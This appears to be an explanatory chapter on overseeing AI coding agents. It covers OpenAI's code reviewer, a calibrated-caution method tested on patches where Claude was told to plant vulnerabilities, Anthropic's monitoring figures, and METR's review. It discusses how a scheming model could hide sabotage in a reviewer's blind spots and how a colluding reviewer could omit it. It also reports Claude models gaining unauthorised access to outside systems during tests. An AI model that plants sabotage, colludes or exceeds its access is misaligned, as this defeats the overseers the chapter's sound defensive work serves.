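OpenAI's automated code reviewer has a different audience. Its comments go to the engineers who submitted the code, and they can ignore it if it wastes their time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they therefore accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for comments that engineers would trust. They wanted the reviewer to make the comments with the highest value according to this formula:

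P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

The formula multiplies the chance that the comment is right by the cost that fixing the problem would save, then subtracts the cost of checking the comment and the expected damage from a false alarm.

Suppose that fixing a bug before release saves 120 minutes, checking a review comment takes 10, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 20. A comment that is right with probability p then saves an average of 120p − 10 − 20(1 − p) minutes, which is positive if p is above about 21%. If fixing a style problem would save only five minutes, a comment about it is not worth making even if it is certain to be right. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook.

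The same formula gives a much lower threshold for sabotage. If catching a planted vulnerability saves 100,000 minutes of work, a warning is worth making when it has more than a 0.03% chance of being right. Even the first-stage flags in the earlier example would meet that threshold.

But the formula values each comment separately, whereas false alarms do more damage as they accumulate, because engineers stop reading the comments. A company that wants high recall against sabotage therefore shouldn't send every warning to its engineers. With staged review, other models can filter out most of the false alarms before engineers see them.

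Better access to evidence can improve both recall and precision. When GPT-5 had only the changed lines of code, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run code. Further training on code review improved the results again. This access matters for the login service, where a session check missing from one file may be harmless if another file performs the check.

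### Different checkers for training and deployment

Trębacz and colleagues advise against using the same checker to train a coding model and to review finished code. In training, the checker should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises some false alarms. It can also have extra information about the task, so it doesn't need to guess what the user wanted. A deployed reviewer has to work with vague requests, unfamiliar conventions and incomplete specifications, and engineers will lose patience if it confidently misreads their intentions.

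A coding model that learns to satisfy an oversensitive checker may pick up habits that make its code harder to review, such as excessive caution or an odd style. This is a practical reason for the separation that Shah and colleagues recommend for safety. OpenAI's separation is only partial, though, because the coder and the deployed reviewer are the same underlying model doing different tasks.

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for approval) a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every pull request inside the company. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer cases in which approved code later needed a bug fix.

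The 52.7% figure doesn't measure the reviewer's precision, because an engineer may ignore a correct comment about a minor bug or make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken one. It also doesn't count the bugs the reviewer missed, since those produced no comments.

### How well the reviewer checks its own model's code

Trębacz and colleagues also compared the reviewer's comments on its own model's code with its comments on code written by people. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change. On pull requests written by people, 53% of its comments led to a change.

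They conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both kinds of code. The gap may reflect how people treat AI-written code, or the kinds of tasks they give to Codex. It could also mean that the reviewer has more trouble judging code written by its own model. These figures aren't enough to distinguish between the explanations.

In a more controlled test, the researchers took bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then varied how much computing the current reviewer could use. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs even with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code. But as it was given less computing, its recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. A company that tests its reviewer on human-written code could therefore give it too little computing to check its coding model's work.

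The test also leaves out any bug that the earlier reviewer missed. If successive versions share a blind spot, the newer one could score well and still miss the same bugs.

### Why catching bugs says little about catching sabotage

Ordinary bugs appear wherever a programmer makes a mistake, whereas a scheming model can choose where to put a fault. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of the faults in most kinds of code, but only 20% in one unfamiliar kind that accounts for a fifth of ordinary bugs. Overall, it catches 80% of ordinary bugs. If a scheming model knew this weakness, it could put all its sabotage in the unfamiliar code, and the reviewer would catch only 20% of it.

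An ordinary bug that the reviewer misses often causes visible trouble, so it gets fixed later, but a planted vulnerability might go unnoticed until an attacker uses it. A fall in later bug fixes is therefore good evidence that the reviewer prevents ordinary bugs, but not that it catches planted vulnerabilities.

If the reviewer shared the coder's hidden goal and reported every problem except the sabotage, engineers would still find its comments useful, so the company could not detect the omission from their reactions.

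The reviewer can still help against deliberate harm. A clumsy saboteur's code may look just like an accidental bug, so the reviewer may catch it, and catching accidental bugs leaves human auditors more time for everything else. Trębacz and colleagues describe the reviewer as one layer of defence and warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### Adjusting caution after each mistake

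A company has to decide how much suspicion is enough to reject an action, and the right threshold may change as the model takes on new work. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) propose a method that adjusts the threshold automatically.

For each decision, the agent offers several possible actions, including a safe default such as doing nothing. The agent gives each action a a usefulness score, U(a). Several weaker overseers also score every action, and the method adds up how far their scores for a differ from their scores for the safe default, a₀:

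Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

Here qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The method picks the action with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a), where λ sets how much the overseers' concern counts.

Suppose a thorough code change has a usefulness of 0.9 and a Δ of 1.5, a simpler change has a usefulness of 0.6 and a Δ of 0.4, and the safe default has a usefulness of 0.3 and a Δ of 0. If λ is 0.2, the thorough change has the highest score, at 0.60, compared with 0.52 for the simpler change and 0.30 for the default. If λ rises to 0.485, the scores become about 0.17, 0.41 and 0.30, so the simpler change has the highest score.

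After each action, the company observes a loss ℓ, which is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it was not, and updates λ:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

The target α is the highest rate of harm the company will accept, and η controls the size of the adjustments. With α = 5% and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel out one harmful action, which is the ratio of harmless to harmful actions at a harm rate of 5%.

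The guarantee follows from adding up these updates. After n actions, λ has changed by η times the difference between the total loss and αn. At some level, L, the overseers' concern outweighs any gain in usefulness, and the method always chooses the safe default. There is then no loss, so λ starts to fall again and never rises above L + η. If λ starts at λ₀, at or below this limit, the average loss is therefore at most

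α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1)/n.

With L = 3, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.3, the second term is 11/n. A 5% target then guarantees a harm rate of at most 8.7% after 300 actions and about 5.1% after 10,000, even if an adversary chooses the tasks.

### Results on code and text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough, a moderate and a minimal patch. In about half the cases, the researchers secretly told it to plant a vulnerability in the thorough patch. The minimal patch never contained a planted vulnerability and served as the safe default. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 read each patch alongside four random files from the codebase and scored it.

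| Method | Patches with a planted vulnerability | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the minimal patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always use the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The harm rates stayed close to their targets, but the gains were small. With a 5% target, the method solved 43 of the 300 problems, seven more than the minimal patches did, but it accepted 15 planted vulnerabilities, a trade few companies would make for a login service.

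The close match to the targets doesn't show that the overseers recognised sabotage, because the researchers reported the true loss after every choice. A company could ignore the overseers, use the thorough patch in a random 9% of cases and the minimal patch in the rest, and also expect a harm rate of 5%. It would solve about 13.5% of the problems, compared with 14.3% for the method. On these figures, using the overseers' scores added two or three solutions out of 300.

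The method's advantage is that it adapts. In another test, the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. The new method kept the harm rate within about two percentage points of the target, while an adjustable majority vote among the overseers let it rise well above the target.

Caution reduced performance less in a text-based adventure game in which players can lie, steal or betray others to get ahead. With a 15% target, the rate of avoidable ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent's average reward stayed about the same. The agent could often do well in that game without behaving badly.

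### What calibrated caution needs to know

The guarantee requires a default action that causes no harm and overseers whose scores distinguish every other action from it. Doing nothing is not always harmless. Rejecting a repair to the login service does harm if attackers are already using the vulnerability it would fix.

The company must also learn whether each action was harmful. Overman and Bayati show that delayed reports only slow the method down, and that random errors in the reports average out over time. But errors about sabotage will mostly go in one direction, because people are much more likely to miss a hidden vulnerability than to imagine one. Each missed vulnerability counts as a harmless action and makes the method less cautious. If the company discovers only a quarter of the harm, it could appear to meet a 5% target while the true rate was 20%.

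Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and the earlier example of ten harmful actions in a million shows why. With a 1% target, λ would soon fall to zero, and the method would then ignore the overseers' concerns. Each harmful action the company discovered would raise λ for only the next 99 harmless ones, so the method would be cautious for about 1,000 of the million actions. A target of 0.001% would match the true rate of harm, but with the values used above, the second term in the guarantee would not fall to 0.001% until the agent had taken 1.1 million actions.

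This method is therefore most useful for frequent failures that people eventually notice. To use it against hidden sabotage, the company would first need a reliable way to find out how much sabotage it was missing.

### Anthropic's monitoring and METR's review

Anthropic has published figures on how often its monitors block or flag activity. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An online monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards and flagged one or two in every 1,000. About 50 high-priority cases a week went to people.

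That is a manageable number of cases, but the figures don't measure recall or precision. The same number could reach people whether the monitors are catching nearly all serious misbehaviour or very little of it.

A search of old transcripts gives a little more information about recall. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The test environments were supposed to have no internet connection but did. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth was in another set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which that search had left out.

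Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses. In the second, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found all four known cases again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The search found all four known cases, which is reassuring, but a search with only 47% recall would also do so about 5% of the time. Anthropic already knew about these cases when it designed the search, which made the test easier. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models, so it may have shared their blind spots. The search's great strength was its coverage, which mattered because missing transcripts had caused the earlier failure.

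METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has assessed Anthropic's broader safety argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models are very unlikely to have serious, unknown misalignment across many situations. If they did, the report says safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, compared with "likely" for known misalignment. The safeguards include monitoring, isolated environments and reviews of code changes.

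In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because they thought the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

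They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples Anthropic left out of the public version of its report. Outsiders who relied on the published figures would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They did not run the monitors on planted failures or draw their own sample of transcripts, so they could not measure recall directly. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews, after an Anthropic announcement about giving independent evaluators more access to information.
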